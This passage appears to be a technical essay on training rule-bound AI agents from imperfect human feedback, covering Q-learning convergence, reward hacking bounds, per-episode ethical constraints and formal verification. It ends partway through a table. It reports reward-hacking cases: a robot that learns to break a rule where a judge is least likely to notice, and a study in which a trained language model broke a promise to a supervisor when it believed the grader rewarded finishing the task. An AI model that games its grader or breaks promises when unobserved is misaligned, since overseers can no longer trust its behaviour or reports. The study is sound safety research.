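Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers in which some judges had to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained without a record of which instruction each judge received can favour harmful answers that look helpful. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, one version of the remedy favoured the harmful answer 32.1% of the time when it used average scores, but 13.4% when it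 used the lowest 1% of each distribution, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

A care robot that judged behaviours by their worst scores might well avoid the fast handover. It would first need comparisons with other behaviours, because a 90 to 10 split between two handovers is compatible with either a narrow or a wide spread of scores. Asking people for ratings instead of choices would recover the average score, provided everyone used the same scale. But if one person in a thousand lost 100 and everyone else gained 1, the average value of hurrying would be about +0.9, and the robot would still terrify that one person. A rule-bound agent has to know whether the person in the armchair is the one it would terrify.

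### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, applied comparisons to self-driving cars that can no longer avoid a collision by braking. Their component chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. It learns from a reward with three terms:

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{base}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{learned}} + \lambda R_{\text{explicit}}$$

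The base term encodes basic safety requirements, and the learned term comes from a Bradley-Terry model of human choices. The explicit term, which is off by default ($\lambda = 0$), encodes a moral theory as either a penalty for each casualty or a penalty of 100 for swerving into a pedestrian.

Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied Kantian or utilitarian ethics, supplied the comparisons. Mbrice and colleagues wrote a codebook that gives the correct action in each of 200 scenarios, and measured success by how often the trained policy agreed with the codebook rather than with the two people. The Kantian answer was always to stay on course, so that version served only as a check that the training worked. The utilitarian answer was the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties.

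The policy trained with human feedback gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5% of the test scenarios, while accuracy without human feedback peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the policy learned ethics as people practise it.

The results do not support such a strong conclusion. The trained policy never swerved left, although that was the right answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice or inaction would not obviously make it swerve right but never left. A technical fault would explain this at least as well, and according to one of the paper's own captions, the cause was a reward model that overfitted noise in the raters' choices. Accuracy against the codebook also does not measure whether the policy learned what the raters wanted, because they were not applying the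 codebook. Measuring that would require testing the policy on raters' choices that the model had not seen.

Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers followed by a single choice, with no driving before or after it. Tests on these scenarios can show that human feedback moved this policy away from the codebook's utilitarian rule, but not how a car would behave on a road or, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge, what people other than these two raters prefer.

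### How much people disagree about robot conduct

A larger group gives a better idea of how much judges disagree. For *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 100 people judge 210 written situations involving a companion robot, with at least 12 people judging each. A typical question is whether the robot should comfort someone who is upset but busy, or stay quietly nearby. On average, the most popular action in a situation was the first choice of only 51.5% of respondents.

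People disagreed less about what was acceptable. In one situation, a robot had a low battery and a task coming up in 25 minutes. Only one person chose quietly keeping someone company as the best action, but 12 out of 17 considered it appropriate. This is encouraging for building a rule-bound agent, which depends more on knowing what people will not accept than on knowing what they like best. Even so, when Xu and colleagues used a language model to vote on the robot's actions under 16 different personalities, in 11.7% of cases the winning action was one the respondent had explicitly rejected.

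Trained judges agree more often, though not completely. For the *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (2025), pairs of trained annotators marked a robot's social errors and successes in videos of real conversations, and could not reconcile their views on 8.7% of the annotations. In *ABHBench* (2026), three of its authors rated 63 possible actions in dilemmas involving androids. Their agreement was 0.94 on harmlessness and 0.80 on obedience, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One dispute was whether an android disobeys its owner by escaping through a window while he is attacking. The raters settled it by deciding that only explicit commands and clear legal norms count when judging obedience. This made their definition of obedience more precise, but it did not show that any of them had misused the word.

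Some datasets filter out disagreement between annotators. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) first dropped candidate annotators whose agreement with the others was below average, then excluded every robot action on which the rest lacked a strong consensus. The remaining labels are reliable, but a robot could score perfectly on them without facing a borderline case.

Another option is to allow more than one answer. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that groups people with similar values and learns a separate set of weights for each group, though so far only in synthetic decision problems. For the cup of tea, the natural group is just the woman herself, but even her answers may not be stable. Xu and colleagues repeated one question for each participant, and 56 of the 99 people with usable answers picked a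 different first choice the second time. One repeated question cannot show whether they had changed their minds, had no settled preference or were not paying attention.

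## What training converges to when the evaluation is imperfect

Standard learning algorithms tolerate a great deal of noise, so a robot can settle on a policy even though the human judges giving it feedback make mistakes, disagree with one another and change their answers. The more serious risk is that it will settle, quite reliably, on the wrong policy.

### The Q-learning theorem

Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes that action, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates the estimate:

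$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

The bracket is a fresh estimate based on one experience, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how much weight it gets. The convergence theorem, in the version given in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), covers any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards. With probability 1 the estimates approach the true values $Q^*$ if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes for each pair satisfy

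$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$$

Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. Their sum is infinite, so the agent can recover from any starting error, while their squares add up to about 1.64, so the noise dies away. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second condition, and the estimates keep fluctuating.

The proof relies on two facts. First, updating with exact averages would multiply the largest error by at most $\gamma$ each round, so an error of 10 would become at most 9.5 when $\gamma$ is 0.95. Second, although the agent has only single samples, the noise, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines as the gap between one sample and its expectation, averages out to zero.

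*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the first step-size condition forces the agent to visit every state-action pair infinitely often. The care robot would have to keep pressing too hard on a bruised wrist forever. A simulated robot can do this, but a real one must leave some actions untried, and the theorem then gives no guarantee about its estimates for those actions.

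### A judge who is wrong one time in five

The reward for an action in a given state can vary from one visit to the next. Convergence requires only that the average reward for each state and action stays fixed. The agent then learns the policy that is best according to those averages.

Suppose a robot can fetch tea by a permitted route or by a forbidden shortcut through a resident's bedroom, and the time saved by the shortcut is worth 7 points. A judge deducts 10 points when it rules that a trip was a violation, but its verdict is wrong on 20% of trips on either route.

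| | Permitted route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 0 | 7 |
| Average deduction by a perfect judge | 0 | 10 |
| Total with a perfect judge | 0 | −3 |
| Average deduction with 20% errors | 2 | 8 |
| Total with 20% errors | −2 | −1 |

False alarms raise the cost of the permitted route to 2, and missed violations reduce the cost of the shortcut to 8. The effective penalty for taking the shortcut is the difference, 6, which is less than the 7 the robot gains. The robot therefore learns to take the shortcut, as the theorem predicts, and further training only reinforces this choice.

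With a penalty $P$ and an error rate $e$, the effective penalty is $P(1-2e)$. In this example, the shortcut becomes worth taking once the error rate passes 15%, and at 50% the penalty has no effect.

A designer who knows the error rate can correct for it. Any penalty above $7/0.6$, or about 11.7, makes the robot obey again. Alternatively, the designer could deduct 13.3 for every reported violation and add 3.3 for every clean report, which gives an average deduction of 10 for the shortcut and 0 for the permitted route. Both corrections assume that the judge errs equally often everywhere. Suppose instead that the judge raises no false alarms but catches 95% of entries by the bedroom's front door and only 60% by its back door. The average deductions are then 9.5 and 6, so the robot goes in by the back door. It has learned to break the rule where the judge is least likely to detect it, even though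 its state does not represent the judge.

The same averaging means that training can converge even when the evaluation is vague or evaluators disagree. If 62% of nurses object to a brisk approach, and a nurse chosen at random each time deducts 10 if she objects, the robot learns the best policy for a penalty of 6.2, which no nurse chose. If the woman is asleep at 30% of handovers regardless of what the robot does, and the robot's state does not record whether she is asleep, it learns a compromise between what suits her asleep and what suits her awake.

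### What breaks the theorem

A hidden factor causes worse trouble when the robot's own behaviour changes it. Suppose a brisk handover saves time worth 3, a fright carries a penalty of 10, and a gentle handover never frightens the woman. A brisk handover frightens her with probability 0.1 if the previous one was gentle, but 0.6 if it was brisk, because she is still tense. The robot treats each handover as a separate task and does not record the previous one.

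While the robot is mostly gentle, a brisk handover appears to be worth $3 - 1 = 2$, so the robot switches to brisk handovers. These turn out to be worth $3 - 6 = -3$, so it switches back. The theorem no longer applies because the average reward for "brisk" now depends on the policy. Adding the previous handover to the state makes the theorem apply again. The robot then learns to alternate between gentle and brisk handovers, which is the best policy for these numbers, although it still frightens her in one handover out of twenty.

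A learned reward model can also go out of date during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies this problem in language models that learn from human comparisons. People compare answers from the original model, but training then changes the answers. Unless the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, the version that best fits the old answers is generally not the one that best fits the new ones. The paper shows that training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

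Their remedy gives old comparisons new weights. If the current policy $\pi_i$ has replaced the original $\pi_1$, a comparison between behaviours $a$ and $b$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(a)\,\pi_i(b)}{\pi_1(a)\,\pi_1(b)}$$

Suppose 10% of handovers were brisk when people made the comparisons and 60% are brisk now. A comparison between two brisk handovers gets a weight of $6^2 = 36$, and one between two gentle handovers gets about 0.2. Retraining the reward model with weights calculated this way improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new labels. Ackermann and colleagues caution that the method does not guarantee convergence to the best policy. It also cannot help with a movement that never appeared in the recordings, because no comparison includes it. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, but a robot may start to make movements that its first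 policy never made.

The third difficulty is function approximation. The theorem assumes a separate estimate for every state and action, but a seven-joint arm with only 100 positions per joint has $10^{14}$ states. Engineers instead use neural networks, where updating the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others. In a standard textbook example, one state has the estimate $w$ and always leads to a second state, whose estimate is $2w$ because it has twice as much of some feature. All rewards are 0, so the correct value of $w$ is 0. With $\gamma = 0.95$, each update in the first state moves $w$ towards $1.9w$, and a step size of 0.1 makes it grow by 9%. If the agent seldom updates the second state, the estimates grow without limit even though the reward has no errors.

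Policy-gradient methods, which dominate the training of language models, adjust the probabilities of actions directly and can get stuck in a different way. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified case with a single decision. In its simplest form, the score that determines the probability $\pi(y)$ of behaviour $y$ grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

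where $V$ is the current average reward. Suppose a robot makes a rough handover (reward 0) 69% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 30% of the time and an excellent one (1) 1% of the time, so that $V$ is 0.19. The mediocre handover's score grows at 0.123 and the excellent one's at 0.008, so the mediocre handover soon takes over. Shang and colleagues prove that such a policy can stay near mediocre behaviour for an arbitrarily long time. A reward function that wrongly gave the mediocre handover 0 would get the robot to the excellent one sooner, so some errors are beneficial.

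They also prove that errors about behaviour are harmless if that behaviour is initially improbable enough, but the probability threshold in their bound shrinks exponentially with the length of training, which makes the result less reassuring for a rule-bound agent. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still train an agent much more slowly than one that gets most pairs wrong, if the accurate model hardly distinguishes between the behaviours the agent currently produces.

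### Rules with no time limit

Discounting gives less weight to harm that occurs later, but a rule such as "never scald anyone" applies equally at all times. A designer can write this rule in temporal logic as $\Box \neg q$, where $q$ means that somebody has been scalded.

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) examined when an agent can learn such a rule with the usual "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. This guarantee requires the agent to come within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible policy, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, after a number of trials that depends only on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. They proved that this is possible for a temporal-logic formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula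 is true. "No scald in the first 1,000 steps" meets this condition, but "never scald" doesn't because a scald could always happen later.

Their counterexample works for a robot that can hold a flask with either of two grips. At each step, one grip has a small probability $p$ of making the lid click shut for good, and the other has the same probability of making the lid come off and scald someone. Otherwise nothing happens. As soon as the robot has seen either event it knows which grip is safe, but until then it can only guess. Yang and colleagues show that it needs at least

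$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

trials. For $\delta = 0.05$, that is 230 trials if $p$ is 0.01 and about 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. No number is enough for every $p$, and the robot does not know $p$. A wrong guess is as bad as it could be, since a robot that keeps using the dangerous grip will eventually scald someone with probability 1. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this problem, the number of samples needed rose steeply as they reduced $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001.

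The time limit helps by making the mistake unimportant. If $p$ is one in a million, the dangerous grip scalds someone within 1,000 steps only 0.1% of the time, so both grips are within 1% of the best policy. The guarantee therefore allows rare violations that a rule-bound agent is supposed to avoid.

Later work obtains guarantees without a time limit by assuming more about the world. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, list several such assumptions, including a known minimum transition probability and a known mixing time, roughly how long the process takes to settle down. The number of samples that the algorithm in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) needs depends on the ε-recurrence time, roughly how long a finite run must be before it shows the behaviour that an infinite run would keep repeating.

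Palasamudram and colleagues' own algorithm does not need the smallest transition probability as an input. In stage $k$ it uses the guess $1/2^k$ instead, and it halves the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure at every stage. Eventually the guess is low enough, and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. The chances of failure have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. The timing of that stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so the staff of a care home could not tell whether their robot had reached it.

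These results also assume finitely many states, but engineers normally describe a robot arm's position and speed with continuous values. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), nobody has yet found such guarantees for continuous states and actions.

### Ethical on average or in every episode

Within a single episode a rule can have a definite limit, and an agent may still respect that limit only on average. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, studied this in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights. They defined three dilemmas in which breaking a rule helps the agent score:

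- in No Killing, it must not kill harmless creatures such as cows, although it can farm plants for food instead;
- in Sustainability, each unit of wood beyond eight per episode is a violation;
- in Proportional Force, it must not kill a hostile creature that was more than five squares away.

The study compared four training methods. The first subtracts 10 for each violation and, depending on the version, ends the episode at the first violation, at the fourth or not at all. The second adds the game reward to the ethical penalty with a fixed weight, and repeats the training for weights from 0.1 to 10.

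The third, Lagrangian training, adjusts the price of a violation automatically. The agent's reward at each step is $r_t - \lambda c_t$, where $c_t$ counts violations. After each round the program updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)$$

Here $\hat C$ is the recent average number of violations per episode, $d$ is the limit, and $\eta$ is a step size. The program keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and a maximum. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $d = 0.5$, an average of 2.5 violations raises $\lambda$ by 0.2. The designer does not have to work out how large the penalty should be, but the limit still applies only to the average.

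The fourth method judges each episode by a utility that depends on its total game return $R$ and its number of violations $v$:

$$u(R, v) = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - v$$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ acts as a gate. It is close to 1 while the agent is within its budget of $k$ violations and close to 0 once it exceeds it, so an episode that goes over budget earns almost nothing. (A stricter version allows no violations and charges 10 for each.)

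A designer can apply this utility before or after averaging over episodes. Suppose two agents both earn a return of 34 in every episode. One commits one violation per episode, and the other commits none in nine episodes and ten in the tenth. Both average one violation, so with $k = 1$ the utility of the average, $u(\mathbb{E}[R], \mathbb{E}[v])$, is 32.9 for each. The average of the utilities, $\mathbb{E}[u(R,v)]$, is 32.9 for the first agent but only 29.6 for the second, because the nine episodes without violations don't make up for the one with ten.

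Singh and colleagues train on the second measure by rewarding each step with the change it makes to $u$. An agent that has earned 20 and killed one cow loses about 21 if it kills another. The best next action therefore depends on how much the agent has earned and how many violations it has committed. Singh and colleagues add both running totals to its observations, because otherwise they would be a hidden state of the kind that makes the theorem fail.

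The experiments consisted of 183 training runs of a billion steps each, followed by a count of every violation in about 2,400 episodes per setting. Without any ethical training, the agent in No Killing had an average return of 37.1 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. The table compares three of the methods at similar returns.

| Method (No Killing) | Average return | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
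|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode utility has a large advantage over the fixed weight. Its advantage over Lagrangian training is small here, about 10 episodes over budget compared with 31, but it was much bigger in Sustainability, where 10% of episodes had more than one violation, compared with 55% with the Lagrangian. The Sustainability result is less secure because one of the three runs collapsed. Singh and colleagues also gave the running totals to an agent with a fixed weight, and it did not match the per-episode agent, which suggests that the advantage comes from the training objective.

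A budget of one still permits a killing in every episode. When a rule allows no violations, the distinction between average and per-episode limits matters less than the table suggests. Violation counts cannot be negative, so an average of exactly zero requires zero in every episode. Penalties, the strictest weights and the strict utility all brought violations close to zero, with similar returns of 30.9 to 31.9. Per-episode training is most useful where some violations are unavoidable and nobody should suffer many of them.

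Proportional Force failed as a test. Singh and colleagues define the violation by distance alone, so killing a distant archer who is shooting at the agent breaks the rule, while killing a nearby creature counts as self-defence whether or not the agent was in danger. They acknowledge that this captures distance rather than threat. No training method could have made up for that omission. There was also little for any method to improve, because even the agent trained on the game reward alone hardly ever broke the rule.

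The other failure involved a utility fitted to comparisons. Singh and colleagues collected episodes from trained agents, labelled the better of each pair by their own rule and fitted a Bradley-Terry model. In No Killing and Sustainability, where some episodes had many violations, the fitted utility fell as violations increased. In Proportional Force, no collected episode had more than one violation, so the model extrapolated to higher counts. At a game return of 40, the fitted utility was −26.2 for one violation and −21.9 for three, so an agent that had already broken the rule once could improve its score by breaking it twice more. Training on this utility lowered the agent's return by about 1.5 and made it no safer.

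### Small errors in a reward, large losses in a policy

The labels used to learn that utility contained no mistakes, and the model was wrong only about cases it had never seen. Fluri and colleagues (2025) showed more generally that a low average error in a learned reward does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how much worse the resulting policy is than the best one under the true reward.

Suppose that a gentle approach from the front has a true value of 9 and an approach from behind, which terrifies the woman, has a true value of −10. The reward model scores the approach from behind at +10 and everything else correctly. If one recording in 1,000 shows an approach from behind, the average error is only $20/1{,}000 = 0.02$. Yet the robot approaches from behind every time, and the regret is 19. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general problem that training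 can concentrate on behaviours where the reward model's error is large. An average error below 0.019 would rule out this mistake, but even perfect accuracy on the recordings would not rule out a mistake about an approach that none of them shows.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that as an agent optimises an imperfect reward, the true reward often rises at first and then falls. The paper gives a rule for stopping before the fall, which requires the designer to know a limit on how far the two rewards can differ. The rule is cautious, so it may stop training that would still have helped.

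Another approach is to keep the agent close to a policy that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers a stand-in reward that correlates with the true one in the situations a reference policy visits, and defines reward hacking as optimising the stand-in until the true reward is lower than under the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower limit on the true improvement:

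$$\text{improvement} \;\ge\; \rho\, g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation, $g$ is the gain in the stand-in reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. Both rewards are measured in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9 and a gain of 1, the guaranteed improvement is at least 0.46 if $\chi^2$ is 2. If $\chi^2$ is 10, the lower bound is −0.41, so the new policy may be worse than the reference policy. If the new policy does anything that the reference policy never did, there is no guarantee.

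Liu and colleagues train the agent against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, and in five test environments this gave better worst-case results than the earlier method. For a care robot, the reference policy could be a slow handover that nurses have watched for months. The guarantee would still apply to the average reward, and somebody would have to estimate the correlation without access to the true reward.

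### Learning what the grader rewards

Unlike the robot that used the back door, which had no concept of a judge, a language model may have learned a good deal about how developers train and score models, and can act on what it believes the scoring process rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect in training because a model that aims to be honest and one that aims for a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty.

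Their test changes what the model believes about the grader. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones. For the other, the preferences are reversed. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, its behaviour depends on that belief. The users' preference must be the opposite of the grader's, because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

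Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later stages acted more in line with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to everyone.

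They then tested a moral conflict, in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

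| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task did not make the late-stage model less honest, since it had broken its promise about as often before seeing any documents. It kept its promise after seeing documents that described a grader rewarding honesty, so its honesty depended heavily on which behavior it expected to be rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

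The result fits the convergence theorem, though the theorem does not cover networks of this size. Training favours whatever policy scores best under the evaluation it uses, and a policy that follows the grader scores well even where the grader is wrong. Højmark and colleagues found support for this in a smaller model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained on tasks where it could succeed by tampering with the tests. On one coding-style choice, the grader shifted the model's choice by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original version.

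The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The finding could apply to a language model that plans a care robot's actions, in which case the robot might be gentle only while the model believed someone was scoring gentleness. It does not apply to a small network that only moves an arm, because such a network has no beliefs about graders.

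## What can be verified, and against which specification

Suppose the makers of the care robot stop its training and announce that they have verified that it does not hurt or frighten the woman. Their announcement combines three claims:

1. In the engineers' model, the policy meets the formal specification.
2. The specification captures the rule.
3. The model matches the world.

A formal proof can establish only the first claim, that a model $M_\pi$ of the robot following policy $\pi$ satisfies a formula $\varphi$ (written $M_\pi \models \varphi$), because both the model and the formula are mathematical objects. The second claim compares the formula with an English sentence, and the third compares the model with a room that has a woman in it. Engineers could formalise the sentence or the room more fully, but somebody would still have to judge whether the fuller version was right.

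### Model checking a handover

Model checking takes a model of a system, defines all its possible executions and checks a logical property against every one (Dennis and Fisher, 2024, *Specifying Agent Ethics*). For a trained policy, the model can be a Markov chain, which is a Markov decision process in which the policy has already fixed the action in each state.

A small chain for the handover might have four states. When the arm is near the woman, it delivers the cup with probability 0.9, pauses because she has moved with probability 0.099, and presses too hard with probability 0.001. From a pause it returns to the near state with probability 0.99, but with probability 0.01 she has leaned forward and it presses too hard. The specification is that the robot presses too hard in at most 0.5% of handovers. In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probabilities to temporal logic,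 this is

$$P_{\le 0.005}(\Diamond\, \text{hard})$$

where $\Diamond$ means "eventually". The model checker starts with the states where the answer is certain: 1 once the robot has pressed too hard and 0 once it has delivered the cup. It then solves a pair of equations for the near state and the paused state:

$$x_N = 0.001 + 0.099\,x_P, \qquad x_P = 0.01 + 0.99\,x_N$$

The solution is $x_N \approx 0.0022$, so the robot presses too hard in about 0.22% of handovers, which meets the specification. The calculation covers every possible execution, including those with fifty pauses, which tests would be unlikely to produce.

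A rule-bound agent needs the probability of hard contact to be exactly 0. The model checker can test this using only a list of the possible transitions, without their probabilities. This chain fails because two transitions lead to hard contact. The engineers would have to make both impossible, for example with a mechanical limit on the arm's force.

The other two claims can be false even when the proof is correct, because the proof covers only the chain that the engineers wrote down. That chain has no state for fright, so a robot that terrifies the woman at every handover can meet the specification. If she has a bandaged hand and moves awkwardly, the probability of pressing too hard from the near state might be 0.004 instead of 0.001. The true figure would then be 0.55%, which is over the limit.

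Real policies are also much bigger. To check a learned controller for a seven-joint arm, engineers usually have to merge vast numbers of states into a few, and merging them badly can create another mismatch between the model and the world. Dennis and Fisher expect programs with explicit rules to be easier to verify than purely learned behaviour, for which testing may be the only option.

### A logic for what an agent ought to do

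The formula above describes what the robot will do, but an ethical rule concerns what it ought to do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, distinguish four statements that ordinary temporal logic runs together. Applied to the cup, they are:

- the woman *will* get her tea, perhaps because she reaches for it herself;
- the robot *can* give it to her, whether or not it does;
- the robot *sees to it* that she gets it, whatever else happens;
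- the robot *ought* to give it to her, even if it fails to.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a deontic logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, because translating "ought" as "always" would make everything obligatory automatically true, and no agent could break a rule. In Horty's logic, the future is a branching tree in which each complete branch, or history, has a value. An action is the set of histories that remain possible after the agent takes it. The agent sees to it that $A$ is true if $A$ holds in every history its action leaves open, and it ought to see to it that $A$ is true if every optimal action guarantees $A$.

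One action dominates another if it is better whatever the other agents do, and an action is optimal if no other action dominates it. Suppose advancing with the cup is worth 10 if the woman sits still and −5 if she flinches, while waiting is worth 2 either way. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal and the robot has no obligation to do either. A later version of the logic compares expected values instead. If she flinches with probability 0.1, advancing is worth 8.5 and the robot ought to advance. If the probability is 0.6, advancing is worth only 1 and the robot ought to wait. The obligation depends entirely on the assigned values and probabilities, so if the designer forgot to count flinching as bad, the logic would imply a duty to advance.

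Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a model checker that determines whether a system has a given obligation, and tried it on a published controller for a self-driving car. They also formalised part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules proposed by Intel, and derived that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident. Results like this are useful for the second claim because they reveal a consequence that whoever wrote the specification may have overlooked, though people still have to recognise that the consequence is bad.

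### Improving a policy under an obligation

Checking a finished policy does not repair it. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) look for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy an obligation. They write the obligation as a PCTL formula with a minimum probability $\lambda$ and keep it separate from the task reward. In one of their examples, a home-care robot earns more by finishing three tasks quickly: reminding someone to take medicine, helping with a shower and making breakfast. The fastest order may break social expectations, such as having breakfast after the shower on most days.

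Their algorithm needs a finite decision process with known transition probabilities, and it considers only policies that never randomise. It works as follows.

1. It finds a starting policy that satisfies the formula, by computing the highest probability that any policy could achieve.
2. For each state $s$, it computes the probability $x_s$ of satisfying the formula under the current policy.
3. For each action $a$ in that state, it computes $Y(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,x_{s'}$ and keeps the actions for which $Y(s,a) \ge \lambda$. Where the formula is already out of reach, it keeps them all.
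4. It switches to the best remaining action if this raises the expected return.
5. It repeats these steps until a full pass changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that the algorithm ends at a policy satisfying the formula, and that no permitted change of action in a single state can improve this policy.

The test in step 3, as printed, does not guarantee the first half of that result. Suppose the robot must have a probability of at least 0.85 of delivering the tea without spilling it. It spills the tea in the corridor with probability 0.1 whatever it does. At the chair it can hand over the cup carefully, which never spills, or briskly, which avoids a spill with probability 0.86. The careful policy therefore succeeds with probability 0.9. The brisk action passes the test at the chair because 0.86 is more than 0.85, and the algorithm will adopt it if it is quicker. The probability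 of success from the start is then $0.9 \times 0.86 = 0.774$, which breaks the obligation. Recomputing the probability from the starting state before accepting each change would prevent this. In their experiments, Makarova and Abbas did check that the final policy satisfied the formula.

Those experiments used two decision processes, one with four states and one with six, small enough to find the true optimum by trying every policy. The algorithm found the optimum in the four-state process. In the six-state process, a robot on a grid had to have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without first entering a hazard, and the algorithm got stuck at a worse policy. Adding random changes of action helped, but even with the best setting, the algorithm found the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs. Missing the optimum matters less for a rule-bound agent than it may seem, because a policy that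 satisfies the obligation but does its task less well is an acceptable failure.

People write the obligation directly as a formula, and the algorithm takes it as given. In principle, an obligation follows from maximising a second, ethical reward, but Makarova and Abbas do not have that reward. They acknowledge that defining it would be circular, because deciding which histories deserve a high ethical value would itself require a logical description of good behaviour.

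### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher describe a case that casts doubt on whether stakeholders could read a specification and approve it. Their smart home followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad effects. One of its conditions is that a bad effect must not be the means to a good one.

The test scenario was a fire in the dark. The home could turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Having the lights on had a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe had a value of 10. The designers expected the home to turn on the lights and evacuate. But people needed the lights on to see their way out, so a bad effect was the means to a good one. The principle prohibited this, and the home did not evacuate anyone.

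The program applied the principle correctly. The mistake was in the specification, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed it when approving the model. The team that built the system could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which makes it a side effect instead of a means.

They recommend checking specific scenarios as well as the reasoning. A designer can use a model checker to find out whether the home evacuates in every fire, by day or night. This tests the second claim, but only for scenarios where people already agree on the right answer.

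### Supervisors that check each action

A program can check each action just before the robot takes it, instead of proving something about the whole policy in advance. Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses such a program, called a normative supervisor, on a small version of Pac-Man with a 5-by-3 grid, one ghost and one power pellet. Eating the pellet lets Pac-Man eat the ghost.

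The rule base requires Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under further rules, moving onto an edible ghost counts as eating it, eating the ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person is not benevolent. At each step, the supervisor translates the state of the game into a list of facts, adds the rules and runs a theorem prover to check whether an action is forbidden. It can penalise forbidden actions during training or block them during play.

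Neufeld trained agents for 9,000 games and tested them on 1,000.

| Training | Supervisor blocks actions in the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
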